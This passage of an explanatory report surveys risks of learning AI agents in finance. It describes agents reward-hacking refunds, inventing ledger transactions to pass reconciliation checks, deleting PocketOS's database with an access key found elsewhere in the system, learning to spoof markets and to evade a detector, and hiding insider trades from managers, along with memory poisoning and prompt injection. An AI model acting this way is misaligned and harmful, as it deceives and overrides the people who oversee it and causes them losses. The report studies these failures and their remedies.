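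where h measures how sensitive the old task is to that parameter. If h is 100, a change of 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5. If h is 1, the same change raises it by only 0.005. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive the version for many parameters. It implies that a small update can do a lot of damage if it changes the parameters on which the old skill depends. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective for moving those parameters, which leaves the others free to change.

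Agents can forget without any change to their parameters. If an agent's notes file has room for 100 entries and the software deletes the least used, a rule for year-end adjustments may be among the first to go, because the agent needs it only once a year. A trading agent could similarly lose its notes about market crashes during a few calm years.

The researchers tested forgetting in all four parts of an agent and found the largest effect in workflows. They had GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrite a workflow for simple customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, so that it could handle harder ones. The final workflow completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. When the rewriting model also received a summary of what had made the original workflow successful, the final workflow completed 52.8% of the simple tasks and did better on the hard ones too. Without the summary, the workflow had accumulated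 so many checks that it rejected acceptable actions. A payments agent that adds a check after every mistake could end up holding most ordinary invoices.

For two small models that retrained themselves on medical questions, penalizing changes to important parameters improved the final scores by only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

### The agent that gave too many refunds

Forgetting makes an agent less capable. Misevolution is unintended, harmful change caused by the agent's own learning, and it can occur while the agent's scores are improving.

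Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns from customers' ratings. Suppose that refunding a $60 order earns a top rating 90% of the time, and explaining the returns policy earns one 50% of the time. If the agent considers only these rates, it will refund everyone, because the ratings don't account for the $60 the company loses on each refund. This is reward hacking after deployment, since the agent raises its ratings without serving the business that uses it.

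The researchers simulated such an agent for 100 rounds, with language models playing both the agent and its customers, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe decisions jumped. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A payments agent that learned from its suppliers' satisfaction could similarly learn to pay early and stop asking about freight charges.

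A larger experiment used 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a made-up history of three successes and three failures, the past success rate of each available action and a new request. In these histories, the actions that had scored well were against the interests of the user or the business. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose such actions in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the history.

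The comparison shows that a misleading history can change a model's decisions, but the researchers wrote these histories by hand, so how often real agents accumulate them remains unknown from this test. The customer-service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, which encouraged the model to prioritize the score.

In the researchers' best-known experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and saved strategies from its attempts. The agent then received 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the saved strategies in its input.

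| Result | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The model refused about 159 requests without the memory and 87 with it. The saved strategies came from legitimate work, and no attacker was involved. The model may have refused less often because it gave too much weight to examples of tasks it had completed and too little to whether it should do the new one.

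However, the memory also made the input longer, and the prompt told the agent to use the saved strategies. The experiment had no comparison with an equal amount of irrelevant text, so part of the fall may have come from length alone. *When Refusals Fail*, a 2025 paper on long inputs, reports that adding up to 200,000 tokens of text shifts refusal rates unpredictably, up for some models and down for others. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of harmful request, so the 45-point fall is a poor estimate for a payments agent.

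Harmful changes also appeared in other parts of agents. A coding workflow's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after 20 rounds of automatic improvement. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them in a way that tended to favor detailed answers, which were often the most harmful.

### What later tests found

Any test of learning over time has to separate changes in the agent from changes in the work it is given. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 1,867 emails from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An email agent with memory committed more and more violations as it worked through the emails, but so did an agent without memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

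The researchers therefore repeated the same 40 requests with copies of the agent's memory from different dates. They counted a violation only if the agent was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the violation rate usually rose as harmless records accumulated. It reached 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at around 10–20% for one that kept only recent exchanges. These rates are much higher than normal use would produce, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

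Some of the errors came from summaries in the agent's memory. In one example, a summary had merged two employees' severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range for European staff. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

The same study tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as assistants to software developers. Each had a saved workflow that could expose passwords. When the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work to the memory, violations increased in all seven combinations of model and software. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on another. This supports the suspicion that length is part of the cause. An agent's memory normally gets longer with use, so its owner faces the risk whatever the cause.

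*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included financial advice in its tests. One kind of misleading memory described gains from investing with borrowed money but left out the losses, and agents that read it gave overly optimistic advice. Across nine models and two sets of tasks, the average share of unsafe responses over three rounds was 76%, 75% and 80% when memories only accumulated. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, it rose from 72% to 85% and then 88%, so biased feedback caused a clearer deterioration in these tests than accumulation alone.

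The comparison without memory also weakens some of the evidence for misevolution. On tasks that required tools, the two Qwen models compared did about equally badly with and without memory. Those failures are weak evidence about the effects of learning, because most of them would have happened anyway. The evidence is stronger on the advice questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe 27% of the time in the first round without memory and 67% with it.

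### Injected instructions and poisoned memory

Outsiders can also corrupt an agent deliberately. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads in the same text input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If an invoice, email or web page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may therefore follow it. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. If the agent saves false information or a harmful instruction for later use, its memory has been poisoned.

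For example, a fraudster might claim by email that the packaging firm has changed its bank account. If the agent acts on the email once, the wholesaler may lose $4,180. If the agent saves the new account number as a fact about the firm, it may misdirect every later payment meant for the firm, even after someone deletes the email.

Repetition also gives a weak attack more chances. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction on 5% of the occasions when it reads it. A single reading succeeds 5% of the time. If the agent stores the instruction and reads it in 50 later jobs, the chance that it follows it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. (This treats the readings as independent. A model that ignores the instruction once may well ignore it again, so the real figure could be much lower.)

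A stored corruption is also harder to recognise, because the note looks like part of the agent's own experience, while the original email came from a stranger. The agent may copy the note into summaries, build it into a saved program or train on it, and deleting the original note would not undo these changes. This is why *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, recommends tracing a harmful influence through every change it causes instead of checking each part of the agent separately.

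*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often stored corruption survives. The agents in the study saved procedures, called skills, after each group of tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to send private settings files to an outside address and to save this as the team's standard setup. Much later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard setup and the agent sends the files again.

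Harm carries over only if the agent saves the unsafe procedure, retrieves it for a later task and follows it. The study covered 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same underlying model. Each agent went through nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session where only its saved skills remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm in the new session.

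The average rate of harm in the new session was 13.1%, and it fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones. Most of the harm therefore came from the attack rather than from learning itself. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16% to 35%, and another six raised it only to 41%. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates did not remove the unsafe procedures.

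An attacker can corrupt what an agent learns through feedback alone, without planting an instruction in the text it reads. For example, customers who want refunds can give the agent high ratings when it grants them, and the feedback r then trains it to grant refunds it should refuse.

### Partial remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce these problems. The percentages below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

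| Remedy | Measure | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that memories are only for reference | Unsafe choices in constructed cases | 71.8% | 51.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Add general safety instructions | Unsafe answers to advice questions | 76.2% | 55.5% | Xie and colleagues |
| Let the agent search the web and correct its memory | Unsafe answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0% | 19.0% | Xie and colleagues |
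| Check skills when the agent saves and reuses them | Harm in a new session | 21.3% | 4.0% | Mao and colleagues |

Instructions are easy to add, but they left about half of the cases unsafe in both tests, and the general safety instructions made little difference on tasks that used tools. Correcting the memory worked much better on advice questions. But most models became worse at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds, so an agent should not be the only judge of its own memory.

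In the tests by Mao and colleagues, checking skills reduced the share of useful tasks that agents completed in the new session from 53.3% to 40.7%, because the checks sometimes removed steps that the agents needed. A gentler version, which tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, kept completion at 52.0% but allowed slightly more harm (5.3%).

Software can also check an agent's retrieved memories before the agent acts on them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97–98% of the violations in their two simulated offices, but roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That false-alarm rate might be acceptable for a payments agent if a warning only sends an invoice to the clerk. A trading agent that has to act within seconds could not wait for human review, so it would need a safe default, such as placing no new order.

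The wholesaler could sensibly start by letting the agent save ordinary notes but keeping suppliers' bank details in a separate record that it cannot edit. A poisoned note could then still cause a bad decision about freight, but it could not redirect the payment. Changes to the agent's tools and instructions deserve more caution because one change can affect every invoice. The firm needs a way to approve and reverse them.

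## Errors that build up in accounting and payments

Bookkeeping is easier to check than trading because a clerk can compare an entry with its invoice in a minute. But a wrong entry stays in the books until someone corrects it, and the agent uses it in later work.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent records the packaging firm's $4,180 invoice twice in March. The recorded amount owed to suppliers is then $4,180 too high from the end of March onward. In April the agent may pay the second copy. Its cash forecast is also too low, so it may put off an order that the wholesaler could afford.

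*Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that matches a file of 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. The agent might drop one invoice, miscalculate an adjustment or start writing each result to the wrong record. A wrong final ledger doesn't show which of these errors happened.

### Small error rates

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 entries a month and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free month is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of an error-free year is about one in 160,000.

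An agent's errors are rarely independent, because it tends to treat similar invoices alike. Suppose the 1,000 entries come from 50 suppliers with 20 invoices each, and the agent gets all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. At the same 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a month with no error rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. The average is still one error a month, but the errors now come 20 at a time. An owner who checked every entry for the first six months would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong.

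Errors of the same kind also tend to be in the same direction. Twenty $100 errors in random directions would typically make a total wrong by about $450, while twenty in the same direction would make it wrong by $2,000.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested 18 models as agents in a simulated payment system. The agents were supposed to go back to the user for confirmation before paying. Ten of the models sometimes skipped this step after a direct request such as "Process my payment", all in the same way. GPT-4.1 completed every payment correctly, but its score implies that it skipped the confirmation in four or five of 1,250 cases, which a check of the payments alone would have missed. The other eight models, including the newer GPT-5.2, never skipped the step.

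Later checks can remove most errors, but a second check helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. The table assumes that errors are independent and that each check catches 90% of the errors that reach it.

| Checks | Errors left per month | Chance of a month with none left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| One | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two, with independent misses | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two that miss the same errors | 0.1 | 90% |

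Using a different model for the second check may not make it independent. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) found in *APEX-Accounting* that leading models from different companies made the same mistake on some tasks. For example, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole business, so comparing their answers would have revealed no disagreement. A bank statement is a better check because its figures don't come from a model.

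### When one error leads to more

An agent's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models made more errors when their input contained their own earlier errors, and larger models had the same problem. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

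Let p be the basic error rate and k the amount that each uncorrected error adds to it. After n entries, the expected number of errors is

E = (p/k) × ((1 + k)ⁿ − 1)

The table uses p = 0.1% and k = 0.05 percentage points, with 1,000 entries a month. The last column assumes that an accountant finds and corrects every error at the end of each month.

| Total errors after | Independent errors | Each error adds to the rate | The same, with monthly correction |
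|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| 12 months | 12 | about 800 | 16 |

The value of k is illustrative, and a real agent's error rate would not follow such a simple formula. But if errors do compound, a good first month is weak evidence that the twelfth will be good, and regular correction prevents far more errors over time than its effect in any single month would suggest.

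### A year of one company's books

AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose published in July 2025, tested models on a year of financial data from a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month by recording and sorting that month's transactions and reconciling the accounts with outside records. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified accountant.

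In Penrose's results, reported in *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before understanding the source data. They then struggled to correct these entries and sometimes gave up.

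Finding the original mistake is hard even for software built to do it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of failed agent runs in which the original mistake came a median of 48 steps before the run ended. The best automatic method identified the exact step in only 13.2% of cases.

AccountingBench covers one company and tested models that are now well over a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The way those models got past its checks is still relevant, because any agent that has to make two totals agree can take the same shortcut.

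### Books that agree but are wrong

The models in AccountingBench had to pass reconciliation checks before moving on, and they did so even as their books became less accurate. Penrose's explanation, quoted by readers in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, is that some models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, although their instructions explicitly forbade this.

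Suppose the wholesaler has paid the packaging firm $4,180, but its agent has not recorded the payment. The ledger shows $56,480 in the bank and the bank statement shows $52,300. The agent could close the gap with either of these entries:

| | Correct entry | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | down $4,180 | down $4,180 |
| Owed to the packaging firm | down $4,180 | no change |
| Miscellaneous expenses | no change | up $4,180 |
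| Ledger matches the bank | yes | yes |

The books still show a debt to the packaging firm after the invented entry, so the agent may pay the firm again. Accountants call an entry made only to force a match a "plug", and making one resembles reward hacking.

An agent can also make this kind of mistake without inventing anything. In one task that Benchek and colleagues describe, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expenses rather than as costs advanced for a client. Because both the client-advance account and the supporting ledger left out the fees, the model, Muse Spark 1.1, found a balance of zero in each. It reported that the two agreed and that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment.

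In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of bookkeeping for digital assets, models posted to a wrong account in 2,328 of 4,248 attempts (55%) and used a wrong amount in only 198 (5%). Most entries with a wrong account had the right number of lines, with one account substituted for another, so they could still balance.

A reconciliation check therefore needs to compare individual payments as well as totals. For each payment, the wholesaler's software could require a matching line on the bank statement, an invoice number, and the same supplier on the statement and the invoice. This would prevent the agent from passing the check by inventing a transaction, though it could still choose the wrong expense account.

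### Newer tests of accounting work

*APEX-Accounting*, from July 2026, is a better guide to recent models, though its makers have commercial interests in the subject. Mercor built it with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The test has 160 tasks set at month-end in ten fictional companies. Each task needs about seven files and has an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria, such as the correct total for an account.

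Benchek and colleagues gave each of nine models eight attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the most of any model. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5% of the tasks perfectly at least once, also the most of any model. But no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts.

These scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. They also excluded tasks that required the agent to ask a person a question. Requiring a perfect result is also a demanding standard, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would complete a typical task perfectly only about half the time.

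The researchers sorted 74 poor attempts by the three best models and found that most failed because of reasoning errors, often after the model had found the right documents. Tool use was not the main problem in any of them. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven attempts, a model worked out a correct figure and later dropped or contradicted it. Changing the software around the models, including letting them delegate work to other agents, raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

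In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, stronger agents made far fewer construction errors than weaker ones but misread instructions about as often. Some entered the full monthly salary twice a month when the schedule was every two weeks. Another recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. If the tax were $5,000, that mistake would overstate the cash balance by $10,000 from that month on.

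### Managing a company's cash

A finance agent may also have to decide when to update the books. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with EnterpriseArena, a simulation of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash and runs for 132 months. Each month the agent can close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. It can look up the cash balance at any time, but only closing the books gives it up-to-date accounts. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

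The researchers report that only 16% of the runs by eleven models lasted the full 11 years, though the survival rates they list for the individual models average 19%. Two finance professionals lasted the full 11 years in every run. The table shows how some participants used their months.

| Participant | Runs survived | Closed the books | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 94.3% | 2.3% |
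| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 20.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.6% | 99.1% |

GPT-5.4 checked the company's position in the first month, then relied on increasingly old information until the cash ran out. The company would still have failed even if every record had been correct.

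Mistral Small closed the books more often than Gemini but never survived, so closing the books was not enough by itself. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned down. By then, the professionals had raised a large cash reserve. The small Qwen model's lead rests on about five runs, too few to show that it is better than larger models. The professionals may also have had an advantage, because their stated experience matches that of the two experts who checked the simulator.

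More recent models still have trouble with long simulations. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Even counting only each model's best run, just Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with. None beat a simple program with fixed rules. The test includes pricing, advertising and product decisions, so it is much weaker evidence about bookkeeping than about managing money over a long period.

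### Documented losses

There are few public cases in which a deployed agent lost money or records in financial operations and the amount, cause and outcome are known. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because a company has little reason to publicise a duplicate payment, and outsiders may take it for a clerk's mistake.

One of the clearest cases is a cryptocurrency experiment from February 2026, in which the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde its own wallet and an account on X. The agent bought small amounts of a token named after it and sent them to users. It also held about 52 million of these tokens from an earlier allocation.

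According to Pash's account in SolanaFloor, a restart erased the agent's conversation history, including the record of that allocation. The agent then bought a few tokens, checked its balance and mistook all 52 million for the new purchase. It sent the whole amount to a user who had jokingly asked for money to treat an uncle's tetanus.

SolanaFloor valued the transfer at about $441,000. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, valued it at about £185,000 and noted that nobody could reverse it. The recipient quickly sold most of the tokens for much less than their paper value because there were few buyers. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, but HODL FM found no public confirmation.

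The agent made a basic bookkeeping mistake by treating a closing balance as a single transaction. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have given the right number. A ledger stored outside the model's conversation would have kept the earlier balance through the restart.

In a second case, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with one command, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. After the deletion, some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

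In The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key elsewhere in the system and used it to issue the deletion command, which the cloud provider carried out without asking for confirmation. PocketOS restored part of the data from a backup, but large gaps remained when the newspaper reported the incident. Crane gave no figure for the loss. The agent later wrote a "confession", but this is poor evidence of why it acted.

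### What can be reversed

An accountant corrects a wrong ledger entry by posting an equal and opposite one, which leaves both visible in the record. But recovering money that has left the firm usually depends on someone else.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Post an opposite entry | Little, unless someone has relied on it |
| Payment waiting to go out | Cancel it | Perhaps a late fee |
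| Card payment | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge | The full amount if the dispute fails |
| Completed bank transfer | Ask the banks or the recipient to return it | The full amount if the recipient has spent it |
| Blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient to send it back | Usually the full amount |
| Deletion of records | Restore a separate backup | Everything since that backup |

Even a ledger entry can have effects that reversing it doesn't undo. If a bank has made a loan based on inflated profits, for example, correcting the profit figure doesn't cancel the loan. The rules for payments are also less settled when an agent makes the mistake. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases by AI agents as murky.

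An agent's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors will cost. Suppose that correcting a ledger entry takes $30 of a clerk's time, and that a wholesaler has a 70% chance of recovering a duplicate payment of $4,180. The average loss from the duplicate payment is 30% of $4,180, or $1,254, about 42 times the cost of the ledger error. At the same accuracy, mistakes by an agent that can send payments cost far more than mistakes by one that only keeps the books.

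The timing of a check matters for the same reason. A month-end reconciliation that catches 90% of errors works well for ledger entries, but it finds a duplicate payment after the money has gone. The wholesaler could let its agent record invoices immediately and queue the payments until the next day. Ordinary software could compare each payment overnight with earlier ones and with the supplier's stored bank details. The wholesaler could then cancel any duplicate before the money left, and the delay would rarely matter for invoices due in 30 days.

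## Manipulation, insider trading and collusion by learning agents

Bookkeeping errors cost a firm money, so its owners have a reason to look for them. An illegal trading strategy can make money for years before anyone outside the firm notices. The concern that agents will learn such strategies comes from a short argument:

1. Some illegal strategies are profitable.
2. The reward measures profit and has no term for legality.
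3. Training tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score best.

If all three are true, an agent may adopt an illegal strategy although nobody told it to.

Enforcement records support the first premise. According to Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) filed and resolved 16 cases of spoofing, a kind of manipulation, in 2020 alone, including one that ended in a record $920 million settlement. Byrd also cites a survey of economic research that found spoofing profitable.

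The second premise is true of ordinary trading rewards, and subtracting the expected fine would not fully fix them. If spoofing earns $15,000 a month and carries a 1% monthly chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $10,000 a month. An agent that maximises earnings minus the expected fine will still spoof.

The third premise depends on where the agent trains. It can learn to mislead other traders only in a simulated or real market where they respond to its orders, not from recorded prices. More realistic simulators, which let an agent learn how its orders move prices, therefore also make manipulation easier to learn.

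### An agent that learned to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 shares and the best offer to buy them is $20.00. The agent places an order to buy another 30,000 shares at $19.98. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their offers to $20.06. The agent sells its 1,000 shares at that price and cancels the 30,000-share order. It has made an extra $60 at the expense of whoever bought the shares.

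Each of these steps is legal by itself, and honest traders routinely cancel orders as prices change. A developer therefore can't rule out spoofing with a list of forbidden actions unless it also forbids cancelling orders.

Researchers recognised early that a profit-seeking learner might prefer to spoof. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, treated spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem in which a trader who can't find a seller at a good price may place a false order to improve the price. In their simulation of a rising market, manipulation earned more than honest trading or holding the assets, although they had listed it among the available actions.

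Byrd's agent had to put the strategy together from ordinary actions. The simulated market contained 1,000 slower traders with their own estimates of the share's value and 10 fast traders who predicted price changes from the order book. Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer and recorded what every trader did. Byrd then trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 sequences held back for testing, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one case.

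Byrd then replaced the spoofer with an agent that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. The agent could buy immediately, place a waiting order below the market price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares or do nothing. Its reward was its profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The agent trained for 10 simulated days, and Byrd then measured its behaviour over another 10.

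To discourage spoofing, Byrd used the recogniser's score Θ, which runs from 0 to 1, in two ways. One version reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $100. The other version did not change the reward but made an action less likely if adding it to the agent's recent history would raise the score. The table shows average daily results.

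| Trader | Recogniser's score | Trader's profit | Result for a typical fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| The same, with unlikely actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

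The learner with all six actions learned to spoof, although it was not explicitly rewarded for doing so. Adding the recogniser reduced its profit by about two thirds, and removing its ability to place and cancel waiting orders reduced its profit by more than 99%.

Most of the money the fast traders lost went to the 1,000 slower traders. The spoofer's profit was less than 1% of the money that changed hands, so an agent can do far more damage than its profit suggests.

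The low scores in the last two rows may not mean that these agents traded honestly. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest trader, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much against them as against the honest trader. The agents may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders, or a way to mislead others that the recogniser missed because it was trained on variations of a single hand-written strategy. Byrd counts only behaviour with a high score as spoofing, and acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects.

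This risk grows if the agent can learn what triggers a surveillance alarm. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulated trader that learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the ordinary business of offering to buy and sell at the same time. Its developers trained it against a detector, so its goal included avoiding detection. A firm that subtracts a penalty from its agent's reward for each alarm gives the agent a similar goal.

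Byrd's experiment is good evidence that pursuing profit can be enough to produce spoofing. It is weaker evidence about how often this would happen, because the agent had only six actions and they included everything a spoofer needs. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in simulations. The models triggered alerts for trading with themselves, but no spoofing-type alerts.

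### The GPT-4 insider-trading test

Insider trading is, roughly, trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to the company or to the source of the information. In the best-known experiment with an AI agent, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of Alpha, a trading agent at a fictional firm (*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, 2023).

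*Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) describes the three pressures on the agent. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, its search for promising trades with low or medium risk failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then told the agent about a merger that was still secret and added that trading on the information was not allowed.

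GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about 90% of those, it hid the real reason from its manager, and it usually kept hiding it when she asked directly. In the demonstration Fortune (2023) reported, the agent at first decided the trade was too risky. It reversed that decision after the users reminded it of the merger and said everyone was counting on it.

GPT-4 had learned what insider trading was during pre-training, and the prompt supplied a reason to do it. The model had not learned to break the law by trying strategies and being rewarded with profits, so this experiment doesn't test the third premise. The experiment does show that an agent can make an illegal trade without being trained on trading rewards.

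Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the result shows less about intent than it seems to. The researchers supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, so the model may have been continuing a story about a desperate trader. The software also chose each word partly at random, so a false sentence in the report may not have been the one the model rated most likely.

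To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov reran parts of the scenario on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favoured the false answer before it generated any words. In one test, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that the chance to mislead her was part of the cause, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording.

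Other results are less consistent with a deliberate plan. An instruction to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose the gains. Compared with giving the models only a goal and a motive, telling them to hide the source of the trade raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so most of the strategy in that comparison came from the prompt.

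These objections matter for assigning blame, but much less for safety. If an agent buys shares using inside information about a merger because its prompt resembles a story, the firm still owns those shares.

### Later tests of deception

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the insider-trading scenario with seven open models, none of them among the strongest now available. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and applied five kinds of pressure. In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager.

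| Share of all runs | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Kept deceiving the manager when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| The same, after training on honest answers | 16% | 30% |
| The same, after further training with an honest smaller model | 6% | 15% |

Working in a team mainly increased the number of illegal trades. Once they had traded on the tip, single agents and teams were about equally likely to hide it in their first report (90.8% and 91.4%). Teams may have made more illegal trades because each agent treated the earlier agent's message as approval. Another possible reason is that the first agent was told to pass on relevant public and private signals, which may have made the tip look like legitimate input.

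Ethical instructions were a poor safeguard when the company's survival was threatened, which was the strongest pressure. Teams given them still kept deceiving the manager in 80% of runs. The extra training reduced this to 3%, although none of its examples involved insider trading.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests honesty more broadly and in more recent models. It has 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a threat, a reward or a lack of checks. On tasks that required tools, the inducements raised the share of deceptive responses from 2% to 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 9% to 36% for Claude Opus 5. With inducements, deception was more common in financial, legal and medical scenarios than in software engineering, where programs can check the work.

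*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had agents do everyday tasks under pressure, including payments and bill splitting, and compared their final reports with what they had done. GPT-6 Astra gave few misleading reports, and Claude Opus 5 gave none in the runs the AI judge could decide. The same Claude model looks quite deceptive in one benchmark and honest in the other. A rate from either is a poor estimate of how the model would behave on a trading desk, and neither benchmark measures how often a model trades on inside information.

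### Pressure without a script

In the earlier tests, the pressure came from the prompt. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looked for deception in a simulation where the pressure came from running a business. Agents based on 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each started with $500, paid $2 a day and could email its competitors. Their instructions were to operate profitably, with nothing for or against deception or collusion.

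Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate prices. About 65% of these contained false claims, often about payments or deliveries that had not happened. Many may have been mistakes. The researchers had a record of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails. Only 33 of these records showed clear intent, although they were summaries and could have left it out.

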